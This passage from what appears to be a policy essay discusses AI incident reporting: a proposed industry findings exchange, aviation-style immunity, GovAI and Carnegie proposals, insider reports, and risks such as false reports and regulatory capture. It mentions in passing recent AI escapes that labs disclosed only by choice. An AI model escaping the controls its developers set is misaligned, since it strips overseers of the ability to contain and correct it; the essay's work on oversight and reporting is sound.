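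Industry has started to build something like the learning system. In August 2026, Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and use them to publish guidance. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that an Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an AI agent, and can monitor all its actions, to a plane's flight recorder. It also reports that the exchange offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose. More than 120 organisations had joined the alliance behind the exchange by early August, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not. Those three and Meta have their own agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the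 Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details of how they use it.

It is still undecided who will host the exchange. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported himself to NASA for briefly entering restricted airspace, argues that aviation's system works because NASA is public, has no enforcement power and sells nothing. The draft for the AI exchange, by contrast, admits governments only as observers without control. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, which seems a reasonable choice because NIST sets standards but doesn't fine companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would combine mandatory, voluntary and public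 reporting with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

Immunity for labs is harder to justify than immunity for pilots. Justin Philip Flores, a reader, replied to Accascina that controllers and radar operators can see a plane go off course without any report, while the public learned of the recent AI escapes only when companies chose to disclose them. A lab that expects nobody to find out gains little from a waiver, so immunity would work best alongside inspections and penalties for concealment. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly suggests protection from liability for developers that take part in reporting, and sanctions for those that misreport deliberately or through negligence. The aviation conditions for immunity could apply to labs almost unchanged: a short deadline, no deliberate violation, no serious harm and no recent record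 of the same failure.

### GovAI's and Carnegie's proposals

In September 2026 GovAI recommended seven changes to the rules on incident reports. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing or internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. The rules would require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and would specify which data developers must preserve. Governments would pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that the fixes were made and share the lessons across the industry.

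All seven are about what developers must do, but several would make insiders' reports easier to check. A standing duty to preserve data is especially useful because without it, the body might have to send a preservation order to one lab, whose managers would then know that somebody had talked. Mandatory near-miss reports would also give the body's staff something to compare with an insider's account. If an insider describes an escape that the lab's reports omit, both the escape and the omission are worth investigating.

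The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a longer guide to California's law in November. Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend an approach they call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. They expect California's first decisions, including how it triages information about incidents, to shape its approach for years. They also want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

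GovAI's plan is more specific about what should change, while Carnegie's explains how the parts of a verification system fit together. Both should include insider reports, which are one of the few sources of evidence that a lab doesn't prepare itself. Most governments would have few existing arrangements to build on. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

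### Objections

A rival or a disgruntled employee could send false reports. The procedure limits the damage because the early checks are private and mostly go to every lab, so a rival that plants a report has to answer the resulting questions too. Someone with inside knowledge could still fool the body for a while by describing a real test and inventing its result, so the body should look for outside records before it confronts a lab. Penalties should apply only to people who knowingly invent claims, since honest senders will often be wrong.

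Labs will object that insiders could leak trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover insiders who report a hazard that breaks no law or who write to a non-profit. Broad confidentiality agreements can also deter people, even when a court wouldn't enforce them. New legislation should cover serious dangers as well as violations, and make such agreements unenforceable against reports to the oversight body. Until then, the body's staff should ask insiders for ticket numbers and document titles instead of code or model weights. LawAI adds that a formal government channel could reassure companies if it handles sensitive material securely.

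Overload comes mostly from conducting inquiries rather than reading reports. Suppose a body receives 400 reports a year and two officials each spend half an hour on every one, which takes 400 hours in total. Opening 133 inquiries at 20 hours each would take another 2,660 hours, and rereading the other 267 reports twice, for ten minutes each time, would take about 90. Two full-time employees could just about manage this. If the number of reports doubled, the body could raise its threshold for inquiries and still read everything. If it received 10,000 AI-written messages, it would need software to group similar ones, and a person would read a few from each group and all those that fit no group.

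Weak legal powers are a more serious limitation. A body that can't demand records depends on outside witnesses, voluntary answers and reviewers whom the lab has chosen to admit. It can put the same question to every lab and publish which ones declined to answer, which exposes no source. It can also refer a case to an authority with more power, such as California's Attorney General. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could address some of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, without new AI-specific powers. But the body can't refer a danger that falls outside every regulator's remit, so some confirmed concerns would lead only to a letter.

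The labs could also capture the body, or the reviewers it relies on. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to dispute, though METR did publish conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. Job moves create a similar problem. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

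A public body can reduce the risk of capture if it pays its reviewers itself, has a legal right of entry, rotates reviewers between labs and bars them from working for a lab until a year or two after they reviewed it. The last rule would make it harder to hire experts, who are scarce. The body should also let outside auditors read a sample of its closed files, because a captured body would do most of its damage by quietly holding reports it should pursue.

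Finally, some concerns are disagreements about policy. An employee may think that a lab should stop training new models, and the lab's logs can't settle whether it should. To identify these cases, the body can ask whether two reviewers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the lab had done anything wrong. If so, the body shouldn't investigate the opinion, but it should still ask the sender which events led to it. If the sender names none, the report stays in "hold and watch". The annual publication can mention how many senders raised the same issue, so that legislators, who are responsible for settling such disputes, know about it.
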